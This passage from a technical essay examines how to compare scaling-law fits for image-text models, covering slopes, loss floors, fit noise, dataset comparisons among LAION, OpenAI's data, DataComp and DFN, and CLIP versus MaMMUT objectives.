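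s = -α · C/(C + B) · (1 - E/L)

At large C, the middle factor is close to 1, so the slope is about -α · (1 - E/L). For the CLIP fit on DataComp, α is 0.227 and the floor E is 0.111. At 10¹² GFLOPs the error L is 0.220, so the slope is -0.227 × (1 - 0.111/0.220), or about -0.11. The table gives the slope of the same curve at other scales and the compute multiplier for a 5% cut in error.

| Compute (GFLOPs) | Error | Local slope | Value of a 5% cut in error |
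|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 0.869 | -0.10 | 1.59× compute |
| 10⁹ | 0.624 | -0.17 | 1.35× |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.421 | -0.17 | 1.37× |
| 10¹¹ | 0.295 | -0.14 | 1.45× |
| 10¹² | 0.220 | -0.11 | 1.60× |
| 10¹³ | 0.176 | -0.08 | 1.90× |

The slope of this curve never gets near the published exponent of -0.227. Over the compute range of Cherti and colleagues' runs, a straight line between the ends of the curve has a slope of -0.116, close to the -0.11 they fitted without a floor. Error therefore falls at nearly the same rate in the two studies, although they used different datasets and one published exponent is about twice the other. Such mismatches are common because, as Li and colleagues note, researchers may choose a formula based on intuition, earlier work or the available code.

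Exponents can mislead even when both curves use the same formula. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) fitted a law with a loss floor and separate terms for model size and data to language models trained with several optimizers. The exponents for model size and data were 0.49 and 0.38 for AdamW, the standard optimizer, and 0.34 and 0.24 for Scion, a newer one. The larger exponents alone don't show that AdamW scales better, because its fitted floor is also higher, at 2.11 against 1.80 for Scion. For a model with 300 million parameters and 9 billion training tokens, both laws predict a loss of about 2.63.

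Nezhurina and colleagues compare the fitted curves' derivatives rather than their exponents. The ImageNet exponents for CLIP and MaMMUT are almost equal, 0.227 and 0.233, but MaMMUT has a lower floor. At 10¹¹ GFLOPs, each additional GFLOP lowers the error by 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ for CLIP and 4.9 × 10⁻¹³ for MaMMUT, which they take as evidence that MaMMUT scales better.

Comparing derivatives works at 10¹¹ GFLOPs because the two errors there are almost equal. But the derivative equals s · L/C, where s is the logarithmic slope, L is the error and C is the compute, so it depends on the error as well as the slope. If two methods have the same exponent and one has twice the error at every scale, the worse method also has twice the derivative and would seem more scalable. Comparing the logarithmic slopes avoids this problem. At 10¹¹ GFLOPs, the slope is about -0.14 for CLIP and -0.17 for MaMMUT, which supports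 the conclusion that MaMMUT is more scalable.

Averaging the curves' derivatives is less informative because derivatives shrink quickly as compute grows, so the smallest scales dominate the average. Nezhurina and colleagues average them at 5 × 10¹⁰, 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹¹ GFLOPs. The smallest scale contributes 67% of CLIP's total and the largest only 4%, although the largest matters most for predicting how big models will perform.

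Curves with floors can also cross twice, because the curve with the lower floor must eventually have the lower error. In the fits to runs with a constant learning rate, MaMMUT overtakes CLIP even though its fitted floor is higher (0.198 against 0.121). The printed parameters imply that CLIP would overtake MaMMUT again a little below 10¹³ GFLOPs. No run in the study was that large, and the floors are uncertain, so this is weak evidence of a real second crossing. Still, one observed crossing doesn't show which method is better at every larger scale.

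The multiplier can also be infinite if the new method reaches an error below the baseline's floor. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues avoid this by fitting the floor on the baseline and using it for every variant, and Ferbach and colleagues also share one floor across optimizers. A shared floor is reasonable for language models predicting the same text, because no model can remove all of the text's unpredictability. It is a stronger assumption for CLIP, because Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the floor partly to the learning method.

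### How noise changes the slope

Five invented runs show how much one result can matter. Their errors follow an exact power law with an exponent of -0.11, and each run uses twice the compute of the one before. In the two right-hand columns, the largest run's error is raised or lowered by 0.4 percentage points, about the difference between Cherti and colleagues' identical runs.

| Compute (GFLOPs) | Exact law | Unlucky last run | Lucky last run |
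|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10¹¹ | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 × 10¹¹ | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| 4 × 10¹¹ | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| 8 × 10¹¹ | 0.239 | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| 16 × 10¹¹ | 0.221 | 0.225 | 0.217 |
| Fitted exponent | -0.110 | -0.105 | -0.115 |
| Fitted prefactor | 4.87 | 4.25 | 5.58 |

If the two right-hand columns came from different methods, the method with the lucky run would appear to scale better, although both follow the same law. At 100 times the compute of the largest run, the fitted lines are 7% apart, and closing that gap would take almost twice the compute. Spacing the five runs a factor of ten apart instead of two would make the slope about 3.3 times less sensitive to the same relative error in the last run.

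The fitted prefactors (a) differ by 31%, but in the middle of the range the two lines are only 0.7% apart. The prefactor is the error the line predicts at 1 GFLOP, eleven orders of magnitude below the smallest run, so a small change in slope changes it a lot. If all five runs have independent noise of equal relative size, the estimates of log a and b have a correlation of -0.999. The law is better written as E = h · (C/C₀)^b, with C₀ in the middle of the data. Then h is the error at a scale the data cover, and its estimate is nearly independent of the slope.

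Ignoring the correlation between a curve's fitted exponent and prefactor can greatly exaggerate the uncertainty of an extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that a series of innovations had made language-model training 3,360 times more efficient by 2023. They tested this estimate by changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction. With the prefactors fixed, the estimate ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. When they instead adjusted the prefactors to keep the curves' values unchanged at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which was inside the range of their experiments, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860.

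Volkova and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they left out one run at a time and refitted the law. AdamW's prefactor for model size was 4,966, with a standard deviation of 4,612. They recommend giving all the optimizers the same exponents and fitting only two factors for each one, one that scales the effective model size and one that scales the effective amount of data. This makes the comparison more stable, but it assumes the exponents are equal, so it can't show whether they differ.

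Comparing two fits one parameter at a time can also hide a real difference, because the parameters are correlated. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate Hoffmann and colleagues' curve fit, estimated one prefactor as 482, with a standard error of 125. The published value of 406 is within one standard error of that estimate. But a joint test of all the parameters, which accounted for their correlations, rejected the published law with a p-value below 10⁻³⁵.

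For two independent fits, the standard error of the difference in slopes is

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The six-run fit to Cherti and colleagues' models gave a slope of -0.114, with a 95% interval of about ±0.019. If two curves were each fitted with that precision, their slopes would have to differ by about 0.022 before the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. An improvement the size of the one Chen, Vegesna and colleagues found would be far too small to detect.

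Pairing the runs can reduce this uncertainty. If both methods have runs at the same compute levels, a researcher can fit

log(E₂/E₁) = log(a₂/a₁) + (b₂ - b₁) · log C

The slope of this line is the difference in exponents. Problems that affect both methods equally, such as a missing model size, cancel out.

A bootstrap can also give an interval for the difference, by refitting both curves many times and recording the difference each time. Plotting the refitted parameters against one another shows which ones trade off. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) did this with 1,500 refits and found that the curvature parameter was almost uncorrelated with the others, because no other parameter could produce the same bend.

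Ordinary resampling is awkward with few runs because it can leave out the largest one, which happens about a third of the time with six runs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) uses a "wild" bootstrap, which keeps every compute level. It measures how far each run lies from the fitted curve, randomly adds that distance to the fitted value or subtracts it from the fitted value to create new data, and fits the curve again.

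### A checklist for comparisons

- Use the same data to compare methods, and the same method to compare datasets. Otherwise, either change could explain the difference. Match the number of passes over the data too, since repetition can flatten a curve.

- Cover the same range of compute. The CLIP curve above has a slope of -0.17 at 10⁹ GFLOPs and -0.11 at 10¹², so one study with small runs and another with large runs could report different exponents for the same method.

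- Use the same error measure, including the same prompts and test images. Even a shared measure may favour one method. Sahoo and colleagues caution that the losses of different diffusion models are not directly comparable, because each is a different upper bound on the true loss. One kind needed 23 times the compute to match the ordinary model's loss, but at 1.7 billion parameters it scored higher on school mathematics problems after further training (65.8% against 62.9%).

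- Tune both methods equally well at every scale. When Chen, Vegesna and colleagues trained one of their new designs with the baseline's settings, its advantage in exponent disappeared. Poor tuning of the baseline can create a false advantage in the same way.

- Count the full cost of each method. *SNOO* (2025), a study of another optimizer, counts the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates. Leaving out a fixed cost, such as training a helper model, changes the slope. Suppose the largest run uses 100 times the compute of the smallest, and each run also needs a fixed step as expensive as the smallest run. Including that step would change a slope of -0.110 to -0.129.

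- Train enough models at enough different scales. To get a 95% interval for the slope of a straight line, one multiplies its standard error by 2.8 with six runs, but by 12.7 with three. Two runs always lie exactly on a line, so they give no estimate of the noise.

- Fit both curves with the same formula and procedure. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that when several sets of parameters fit equally well, the choice of optimization algorithm determines which set the researcher gets. Two exponents could therefore differ because of the fitting software.

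- Give an interval for the difference in slopes as well as for each slope. Slopes of -0.110 ± 0.010 and -0.125 ± 0.010 have overlapping intervals, but if the fits are independent, the difference is 0.015 ± 0.014, which excludes zero.

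## Comparing training datasets: LAION, OpenAI's data, DataComp and DFN

Because OpenAI's training data is private, Cherti and colleagues could compare it with LAION only through the finished models. They fitted one power law to the best of their own models and another to three of OpenAI's, ViT-B/32, B/16 and L/14. These are the exponents:

| Test | LAION | OpenAI's data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | -0.11 | -0.16 |
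| ImageNet robustness sets | -0.13 | -0.24 |
| MS-COCO image retrieval | -0.08 | -0.05 |
| Flickr30K image retrieval | -0.19 | -0.10 |

The robustness figure is an average over five test sets that use ImageNet's classes but harder or less typical images, such as sketches. Flickr30K is a retrieval test like MS-COCO, with 1,000 images instead of 5,000.

Error falls faster with OpenAI's data on the two classification measures and faster with LAION on the two retrieval measures. The differences are large if they hold. On Flickr30K, for example, halving the error would take about 38 times the compute with LAION and about 1,000 times with OpenAI's data. If one dataset were simply cleaner, error should fall faster with it on both kinds of test, so cleanliness alone would not explain these results.

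### How OpenAI and LAION selected their pairs

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs for each. The queries included common words from English Wikipedia and every concept in WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so OpenAI in effect searched the web for ImageNet's classes by name.

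LAION's developers took their pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered them by image-text similarity using OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The filter tends to keep captions that describe their images well, but it doesn't ensure that any particular subject appears.

Cherti and colleagues suggest that these procedures cause the reversal. OpenAI's selection may have brought its data closer to ImageNet, while LAION's filter selected for the match between image and caption that a retrieval test measures. They did not test this explanation, but they propose changing the filter, for example from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14, and measuring the curves again.

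### What the controls rule out

The compared models have the same architectures and similar training recipes. The main known difference is batch size, but its effect in the control runs was too small to explain the gap. OpenCLIP's code is also unlikely to be the cause, since models trained with it did no worse than OpenAI's when both used the same training images.

Another possible cause is that the training data contain test images. Cherti and colleagues searched LAION-400M and found near-copies of about 1% of the test images in ImageNet, MS-COCO and Flickr30K. The share was higher for two of the robustness sets, at 3.8% for ImageNet-R and 5.2% for ImageNet-Sketch. Removing the copied images from those two sets changed the accuracy of ViT-H/14 by about 0.1 points or less. The simple search method may have missed some copies, but leaked images probably didn't affect LAION's curves much.

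These controls can't isolate the data completely. The decisive experiment would train OpenCLIP on OpenAI's pairs, and only OpenAI could run it.

### OpenAI's line measures model size

LAION's fitted line follows the compute frontier, while OpenAI's shows the effect of increasing model size alone, because all three OpenAI models saw about 12.8 billion samples.

A fairer comparison uses LAION models of the same three sizes with about the same number of samples. LAION-400M is the closest match, because it also has about 400 million unique pairs and its models made 32 passes over them, as OpenAI's did. These are the ImageNet accuracies, with slopes calculated here by fitting a line to each set of three errors:

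| Model | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 62.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3% | 67.0% | 68.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Slope | -0.164 | -0.127 | -0.133 |

The slopes differ by 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.05 in the published exponents. The LAION-400M control runs with smaller batches, which are closer to OpenAI's batch size, give an exponent of -0.126. A fit in the supplement by Cherti and colleagues, restricted to runs of at least 13 billion samples, agrees with this, with exponents of -0.13 for LAION and -0.16 for OpenAI.

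The smaller gap of 0.035 is probably still real. If every run varied as much as Cherti and colleagues' two identical runs, the standard error of the difference between two such slopes would be about 0.007. OpenAI's lead over LAION-400M also grows steadily with model size, from 0.1 points to 1.3 and then 2.5. But with the smaller gap, each tenfold increase in compute would improve OpenAI's error relative to LAION's by about 8%, rather than the 11% implied by the published gap.

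The same calculation for the other tests leaves the reversal intact:

| Test | OpenAI's data, published | LAION-400M, 13 billion samples | LAION-2B, 13 billion samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet robustness sets | -0.24 | -0.14 | -0.15 |
| MS-COCO image retrieval | -0.05 | -0.08 | -0.09 |
| Flickr30K image retrieval | -0.10 | -0.20 | -0.22 |

Training on LAION also gives much lower retrieval error for the same compute. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 61.1% on MS-COCO, slightly below the 61.9% of a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M with a twelfth of the compute. The differences on ImageNet are much smaller. There, a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B scored 75.2%, against 75.5% for OpenAI's, after seeing 2.7 times as many samples.

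The true frontier for OpenAI's data would probably have a shallower slope than -0.16, because ViT-B/32 is a poor choice for its compute. On LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 reached 62.7% after 3 billion samples, using about two-thirds of the compute that ViT-B/32 needed for 63.2%. Slightly longer training would probably have put ViT-B/16 ahead. If the same is true of OpenAI's data, the frontier starts below OpenAI's ViT-B/32 point and the line from there to ViT-L/14 is less steep, though nobody outside OpenAI can measure by how much.

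### Evidence from ResNets

OpenAI also trained CLIP models with ResNets, an older kind of image encoder built from convolutions. Cherti and colleagues fitted a line to these as well and found exponents of -0.13 on ImageNet and -0.05 on MS-COCO. They read this as the same pattern, since the line is steeper than LAION's -0.11 on ImageNet and shallower than its -0.08 on MS-COCO.

The retrieval result is good support, because two quite different architectures trained on OpenAI's data have the same exponent. The ImageNet result is weaker support, because the exponent of -0.13 is closer to LAION's published value than to that of OpenAI's transformers, and it equals the slope of the LAION models at a fixed number of samples. Part of the -0.16 may therefore come from how vision transformers improve with size on this data, and not from the data alone.

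### Classification tests that favour LAION

The division between classification and retrieval becomes less clear with more tests. In the same supplement there are exponents for eight other classification sets, again for runs of at least 13 billion samples:

| Test | What the images show | LAION | OpenAI's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | car models | -0.29 | -0.25 |
| DTD | textures | -0.10 | -0.09 |
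| EuroSAT | land use from satellites | -0.13 | -0.12 |
| RESISC45 | scenes from the air | -0.12 | -0.12 |
| SUN397 | places | -0.08 | -0.06 |
| GTSRB | traffic signs | -0.08 | -0.12 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | -0.11 | -0.33 |
| SVHN | house numbers | -0.06 | -0.19 |

The exponents for average error over the eight test sets are -0.11 for LAION and -0.16 for OpenAI, the same as on ImageNet. But OpenAI's exponent is steeper on only three of the sets (traffic signs, handwritten digits and house numbers), which all require the model to recognise symbols. LAION's is as steep or steeper on the other five.

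Some of these exponents are very uncertain. On MNIST, for example, a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M scored 76%, while one trained on LAION-2B for more than twice as long scored 54%, so a straight line fitted to such results means little. Still, OpenAI's data does not consistently scale better on classification.

On ImageNet, however, OpenAI's advantage appears even without class names. Cherti and colleagues tested this with linear probes, discarding the text encoder, freezing the image encoder, and training a simple classifier on its image vectors using labelled photographs. With ImageNet's full training set, the exponent was -0.12 for LAION and -0.18 for OpenAI. OpenAI's data therefore seems to produce image vectors that separate ImageNet's classes better, in addition to any benefit from the text encoder's handling of class names. This fits the idea that the selection of OpenAI's data favoured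 ImageNet's subjects.

A steep slope can also be a sign of a bad start. After further training on the Cars images, OpenAI's models had an exponent of -0.45 and LAION's had -0.28, yet the LAION model was better at every size:

| Model, after 13 billion samples | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 72.2% | 84.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.1% | 89.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 90.9% | 92.4% |

OpenAI's models improve faster with compute here but still trail, so LAION is still the better choice for models of these sizes. On ImageNet, the two start with equal error and OpenAI's models improve faster, so their steeper slope does give them lower error within the measured range.

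### A denser comparison: Re-LAION and DataComp

Nezhurina and colleagues repeated the comparison with their larger grid of models and run lengths. Their copy of Re-LAION has 1.4 billion pairs because about 30% of the links no longer worked when they downloaded it. They plotted OpenAI's three models beside the fitted curve and, like Cherti and colleagues, concluded that OpenAI's data scales better on ImageNet and worse on MS-COCO retrieval.

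The new curve makes LAION's side of the comparison more reliable because it comes from many more runs, with far less repeated data. OpenAI's side still consists of the same three models, so it is no more reliable than before.

For DataComp, the new dataset in the comparison, developers collected 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl and applied two filters. The first, a stricter version of LAION's filter, kept the 30% of pairs whose image and text OpenAI's ViT-L/14 rated most similar. The second deliberately favored ImageNet's subjects by grouping the images by appearance and keeping the groups closest to ImageNet's training images.

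As one would expect from that design, error on ImageNet fell faster with DataComp than with Re-LAION for both CLIP and MaMMUT, while on MS-COCO retrieval the two datasets were about equal, with Re-LAION slightly ahead. Nezhurina and colleagues describe DataComp as an improved Re-LAION that matches OpenAI's data on classification and beats it on retrieval. If so, a dataset can be made more like ImageNet with little loss in retrieval performance, and the reversal between LAION and OpenAI's data did not reflect a necessary trade-off.

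They give fitted parameters for DataComp but only plots for Re-LAION, so readers can't calculate the difference between the slopes or its uncertainty. A rough check is possible with Cherti and colleagues' ViT-L/14, trained on 3 billion samples from LAION-2B:

| Test | LAION-2B model's error | DataComp curve at the same compute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.311 | 0.238 | 7.3 points |
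| MS-COCO image retrieval | 0.338 | 0.325 | 1.3 points |

Besides using different data, Nezhurina and colleagues tuned each run and used a learning rate four times as high for this model size. But better tuning should have helped on both tests, and nearly all the improvement is on ImageNet, so the choice of data is the more likely explanation.

The parameters also allow a comparison with OpenAI's models at equal compute. The DataComp curve has much lower ImageNet error at all three points:

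| OpenAI model | Compute (GFLOPs) | Its error | DataComp curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 0.367 | 0.271 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.1 × 10¹¹ | 0.317 | 0.239 |
| ViT-L/14 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 0.245 | 0.203 |

Over this range the DataComp curve has a slope of about -0.12, shallower than OpenAI's -0.16. This does not show that OpenAI's data scales better, because the DataComp curve follows the best model for each amount of compute, while OpenAI's smaller models are far from the best size for theirs. Some of OpenAI's steeper slope comes from moving to a better-matched model size. The DataComp curve also assumes little repetition of the training data, whereas OpenAI's models repeated theirs more.

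### DFN's lead and its limits

DFN is named after the data filtering network that selected it, a model trained to judge which image-caption pairs are worth keeping. Its developers applied this filter to the same pool of 12.8 billion pairs that DataComp came from. Dead links again reduced the downloaded version to 1.4 billion pairs, so all three of Nezhurina and colleagues' datasets are the same size and would repeat at the same rate during training. Since DataComp and DFN also share a pool, comparing them almost isolates the effect of the filter.

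Training on DFN gave the lowest errors on both ImageNet and MS-COCO, for both CLIP and MaMMUT. Nezhurina and colleagues present this as one of their two main findings in the abstract of the NeurIPS version of their paper.

The DFN runs were much smaller than the others, and the comparison between all three datasets stops at 10¹¹ GFLOPs. Even a ViT-L/14 at DFN's limit of about 300 million samples uses 5.2 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, about a twentieth of the compute of the largest CLIP run on DataComp. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that DFN's trend is more uncertain because it is based on fewer measurements, but they consider the result clear.

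The short runs may have made DFN look worse than it is. On DataComp, every CLIP model on the frontier above 4.4 × 10⁹ GFLOPs was trained for at least 640 million samples. DFN's models at that level of compute were trained for at most half as many, so they were probably too large for such short training. If the comparison included DataComp's longer runs, DFN led despite this disadvantage.

The available large models suggest that DFN's lead persists at larger scale, since a ViT-L/14 trained on the full DFN-2B reached 81.4% on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% for DataComp. The lead is harder to extrapolate from the DFN runs because none of them repeated any data, while a run of 12.8 billion samples would pass over the dataset about nine times. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, the filtered data lost its lead in long training, but it was a much smaller set than its rival, and the datasets here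 are equal in size.

The choice of tests is a more serious problem. DFN's developers had fine-tuned the filter model on ImageNet and MS-COCO, the two benchmarks that Nezhurina and colleagues used to compare the datasets. A filter that has learned what ImageNet photographs and MS-COCO captions look like will tend to keep similar pairs, so models trained on those pairs should do well on the two tests even if no test images leaked into the training data. DataComp has the same problem on ImageNet but not on MS-COCO.

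DFN's lead therefore shows that the filter works well for these benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that DFN is the better dataset for satellite images or house numbers, because rankings can change considerably from one classification test to another, as they did in the LAION comparison. Nezhurina and colleagues compared the datasets only on ImageNet and MS-COCO. They also fit curves to an average over 35 classification tasks, but used those curves to compare CLIP with MaMMUT on DataComp.

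### Other uses of curves to choose data

Dataset developers have mostly compared datasets at a few fixed scales. Nezhurina and colleagues point out that the original DataComp study chose between filters this way and fitted no scaling laws, so it is unclear whether its rankings hold for larger models.

In 2025, Wei and colleagues also fitted curves to CLIP models trained on DFN data, but to compare training methods rather than datasets. To choose a dataset size for each number of samples seen, they trained ViT-B/16 on subsets of between 144 and 624 million pairs and used the lowest error. They then trained ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 on subsets of the same sizes. A similar procedure could compare filters by applying each one to the same pool at several strengths and fitting a curve to the best result at each level of compute. That would come close to the experiment that Cherti and colleagues proposed,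 provided the tests had played no part in building the filters.

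## Comparing training objectives: contrastive, sigmoid and captioning losses

New training objectives for image-text models are usually introduced with new data. Google's SigLIP models, for example, score higher than OpenAI's CLIP models, but Google also trained them on different images and for longer, so the scores don't show how much the objective contributed. Nezhurina and colleagues trained CLIP and four alternatives on the same dataset, DataComp, and compared their error curves. They ran a dense grid of training runs only for CLIP and MaMMUT, so the evidence on the other three, SigLIP, CoCa and Cap, is thinner.

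### How the objectives differ

SigLIP is CLIP with a different loss. CLIP's softmax makes all the captions in a batch compete for each image. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, instead treat every combination of an image and a caption as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the two belong together:

loss = -(1/n) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ(zᵢⱼ · (t · sᵢⱼ + b))

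Here n is the batch size, sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, and zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and -1 for any other combination. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)), turns a score into a probability. The model learns the scale t and the offset b during training. (The sign of b here follows the paper's pseudocode. The paper's printed formula has the opposite sign.) At the starting values, t = 10 and b = -10, an image and a caption with zero similarity have a match probability of about 1 in 22,000. This is a sensible starting point for a large batch because almost all its combinations are mismatched.

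In the three-pair batch used earlier to explain CLIP's loss, the bus photo's scaled similarities to the dog, bus and soup captions were 3, 4 and 1. With an offset of -3.5, the sigmoid gives match probabilities of 0.38, 0.62 and 0.08, and the losses are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.08. Removing the soup pair would leave the dog and bus losses unchanged, because no caption's probability depends on the others.

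*MaMMUT* (Kuo, Piergiovanni and colleagues, 2023) adds a captioning loss to the contrastive loss. The captioning loss penalises the model for giving a low probability to each next token of the true caption. The image encoder runs once, and the text network runs twice with the same weights. In the first pass, the text network reads the whole caption without the image and produces the text vector for the contrastive loss. In the second, it predicts the caption one token at a time from the image and the earlier tokens. The open version that Nezhurina and colleagues built uses CLIP's softmax for the contrastive part, while the original uses a sigmoid-based loss that gives more weight to difficult image-caption combinations. Their comparison therefore tests what captioning adds to standard CLIP, not the original MaMMUT recipe.

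CoCa, short for Contrastive Captioner, uses the same two kinds of loss but needs only one text pass. *CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) splits the text network in half. The lower layers process the text without the image, and their output supplies the text vector. The upper layers use the image to predict the caption. Cap, the fifth method, uses only the captioning loss and produces no text vector.

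### MaMMUT overtakes CLIP

CLIP has lower error at small compute, but MaMMUT overtakes it between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ GFLOPs on both ImageNet classification and MS-COCO retrieval. Nezhurina and colleagues found this pattern on all three of their datasets (DataComp, Re-LAION and DFN), and on DataComp with both cosine and constant learning rates. At larger scales, MaMMUT also does better on the average of 35 classification tests and on the ImageNet robustness sets. The evidence is weakest on DFN, where the largest MaMMUT model (L/14, trained on about 300 million samples) used 6 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs. The curves there cross close to 10¹¹ GFLOPs, at or just beyond the end of the data.

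For ImageNet on DataComp, the fitted curves have nearly equal exponents (0.227 for CLIP and 0.233 for MaMMUT) but different floors (0.111 and 0.076). They give these errors:

| Compute (GFLOPs) | CLIP error | MaMMUT error | Compute CLIP needs to match MaMMUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 0.624 | 0.689 | 0.55× |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.421 | 0.448 | 0.69× |
| 10¹¹ | 0.295 | 0.295 | 1.0× |
| 10¹² | 0.220 | 0.204 | 2.0× |

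At 10¹² GFLOPs, the slope on logarithmic axes is about -0.11 for CLIP and -0.15 for MaMMUT, because less of MaMMUT's error is floor.

The ImageNet curves cross at about 9 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, but rounding in the printed parameters could move that point by up to a factor of two. The retrieval curves cross earlier, near 2 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs.

An experiment by Kuo and colleagues is consistent with a crossing in this region. They trained a base-size model on about 2 billion samples, once with only the contrastive loss and once with both losses. Judging by the compute used for similar models, each run took about 10¹¹ GFLOPs. The two objectives were about even on retrieval. Adding the captioning loss raised the share of MS-COCO captions for which the right image came first from 38.2% to 38.7%, and lowered the corresponding figure for text retrieval from 54.8% to 54.3%. Captioning helped much more with answering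 questions about images (71.7% against 63.5%), which the error curves for classification and retrieval don't measure.

The weight of the captioning loss matters too. Kuo and colleagues found that image retrieval fell from 40.8% to 37.3% when they changed the ratio of contrastive to captioning weight from 4:1 to 1:4. Nezhurina and colleagues used equal weights at every scale. A lower captioning weight might have improved their small MaMMUT models and moved the crossing to lower compute.

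### Why CLIP leads in small runs

The second text pass makes MaMMUT more expensive per image-caption pair, and the extra cost is much larger for small models:

| Image encoder | CLIP (GFLOPs per pair) | MaMMUT (GFLOPs per pair) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| S/32 | 5.51 | 13.91 | 2.5 |
| S/16 | 11.75 | 20.72 | 1.8 |
| L/14 | 168.61 | 202.56 | 1.2 |
| H/14 | 370.28 | 464.39 | 1.25 |

Kuo and colleagues report an overhead of about 16%, but for a model whose huge image encoder accounts for most of the compute. In an S/32 model, most of the compute goes to the text network, so running it again with access to the image more than doubles the total. For the same compute, a MaMMUT S/32 can process only 40% as many pairs as a CLIP S/32.

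CLIP's lower compute per pair is enough to explain its early lead. At 10⁹ GFLOPs, where the best models are S/32 and S/16, CLIP needs 0.55 times MaMMUT's compute. If both methods learned equally well from each pair, the difference in compute per pair alone would put this ratio between 0.40 and 0.57.

MaMMUT's shrinking compute overhead also explains part of its steeper curve. Between 10⁹ and 10¹² GFLOPs, the compute advantage shifts in MaMMUT's favour by a factor of 3.7. Over the same range, the ratio of MaMMUT's compute per pair to CLIP's falls from around 2 to 1.2, which accounts for roughly a third to a half of the shift. The rest presumably comes from learning more from each pair. At 3.07 billion samples, for example, the L/14 models reached 78.4% with MaMMUT and 76.6% with CLIP. The falling overhead can't keep helping for long, because the ratio can't drop below 1. It is already slightly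 higher for H/14 than for L/14, since the H model has a deeper text network. A curve fitted mostly to small and medium models may therefore exaggerate how much faster MaMMUT will improve at larger scales.

### How far the lead extends

The largest models in the grid give some reason for caution. MaMMUT's lead over CLIP on ImageNet shrank from 1.8 points at L/14 to 1.0 at H/14, where MaMMUT reached 79.4% and CLIP 78.4%. Part of each lead is due to MaMMUT's higher compute. Adjusting CLIP's accuracy along its fitted curve to match MaMMUT's compute reduces the lead to 1.3 points at L/14 and 0.5 at H/14, whereas the fitted curves imply that it should have grown from 1.4 to 1.8 points.

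Four runs are too few to settle this. Chance could easily produce such a drop if runs vary as much as Cherti and colleagues' two ViT-B/32 models did. Chance is a less likely explanation if runs vary as little as they did for Zhai and colleagues, who repeated a B/16 run on 3 billion samples five times and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points. The MaMMUT H/14 may also have had less suitable settings than the CLIP one. Still, the grid's only direct measurements above 10¹² GFLOPs don't show the lead growing.

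The fitted floors are also inconsistent from one fit to another. This table gives them for all the published CLIP and MaMMUT fits, along with the compute at which the curves cross:

| Fit | CLIP's floor | MaMMUT's floor | MaMMUT overtakes CLIP (GFLOPs) | CLIP overtakes MaMMUT again (GFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, cosine schedule | 0.111 | 0.076 | 9 × 10¹⁰ | never |
| Image retrieval, cosine schedule | 0.216 | 0.212 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | never |
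| ImageNet, constant rate | 0.121 | 0.198 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10¹² |
| Image retrieval, constant rate | 0.089 | 0.249 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Segmentation | 0.468 | 0.498 | 9 × 10⁸ | 6 × 10¹² |

In the last three fits, CLIP has the lower error floor and overtakes MaMMUT again. For ImageNet and segmentation, this second crossing is well beyond the measured range. For retrieval with a constant learning rate, it is right at the edge of that range, near the 1.43 × 10¹² GFLOPs used by the largest MaMMUT run in the grid.

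These second crossings are not good evidence that CLIP will eventually have the lower error, because the fitted floors are uncertain. For example, MaMMUT's constant-rate floor of 0.198 on ImageNet can't be a real limit, since an L/14 that Nezhurina and colleagues trained for longer reached an error of 0.197.

But the same weakness applies to the claim that MaMMUT will stay ahead. Even with the same schedule, the size of its lead depends on the choice of fit. At 2.14 × 10¹² GFLOPs, the curve of error against compute predicts an accuracy of 81.6% for MaMMUT and 79.6% for CLIP. Nezhurina and colleagues also fitted error against samples seen and applied that fit at the estimated best number of samples, which gives 79.8% and 79.4%. That shrinks the lead from 2 points, which would be worth having, to 0.4, which could easily be noise. The crossing near 10¹¹ GFLOPs is well supported, as is MaMMUT's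 lead up to about 10¹². We don't know which method would be better at 10¹³ or 10¹⁴, and more runs of small models won't settle it.

### Segmentation

Segmentation means labelling every pixel of an image by what it shows. To test it, Nezhurina and colleagues attached a simple output layer to each trained image encoder and trained both on ADE20K, a set of labelled scenes. The error is one minus the mean overlap between predicted and true regions. The test doesn't use the text network, so any advantage must come from the image encoder.

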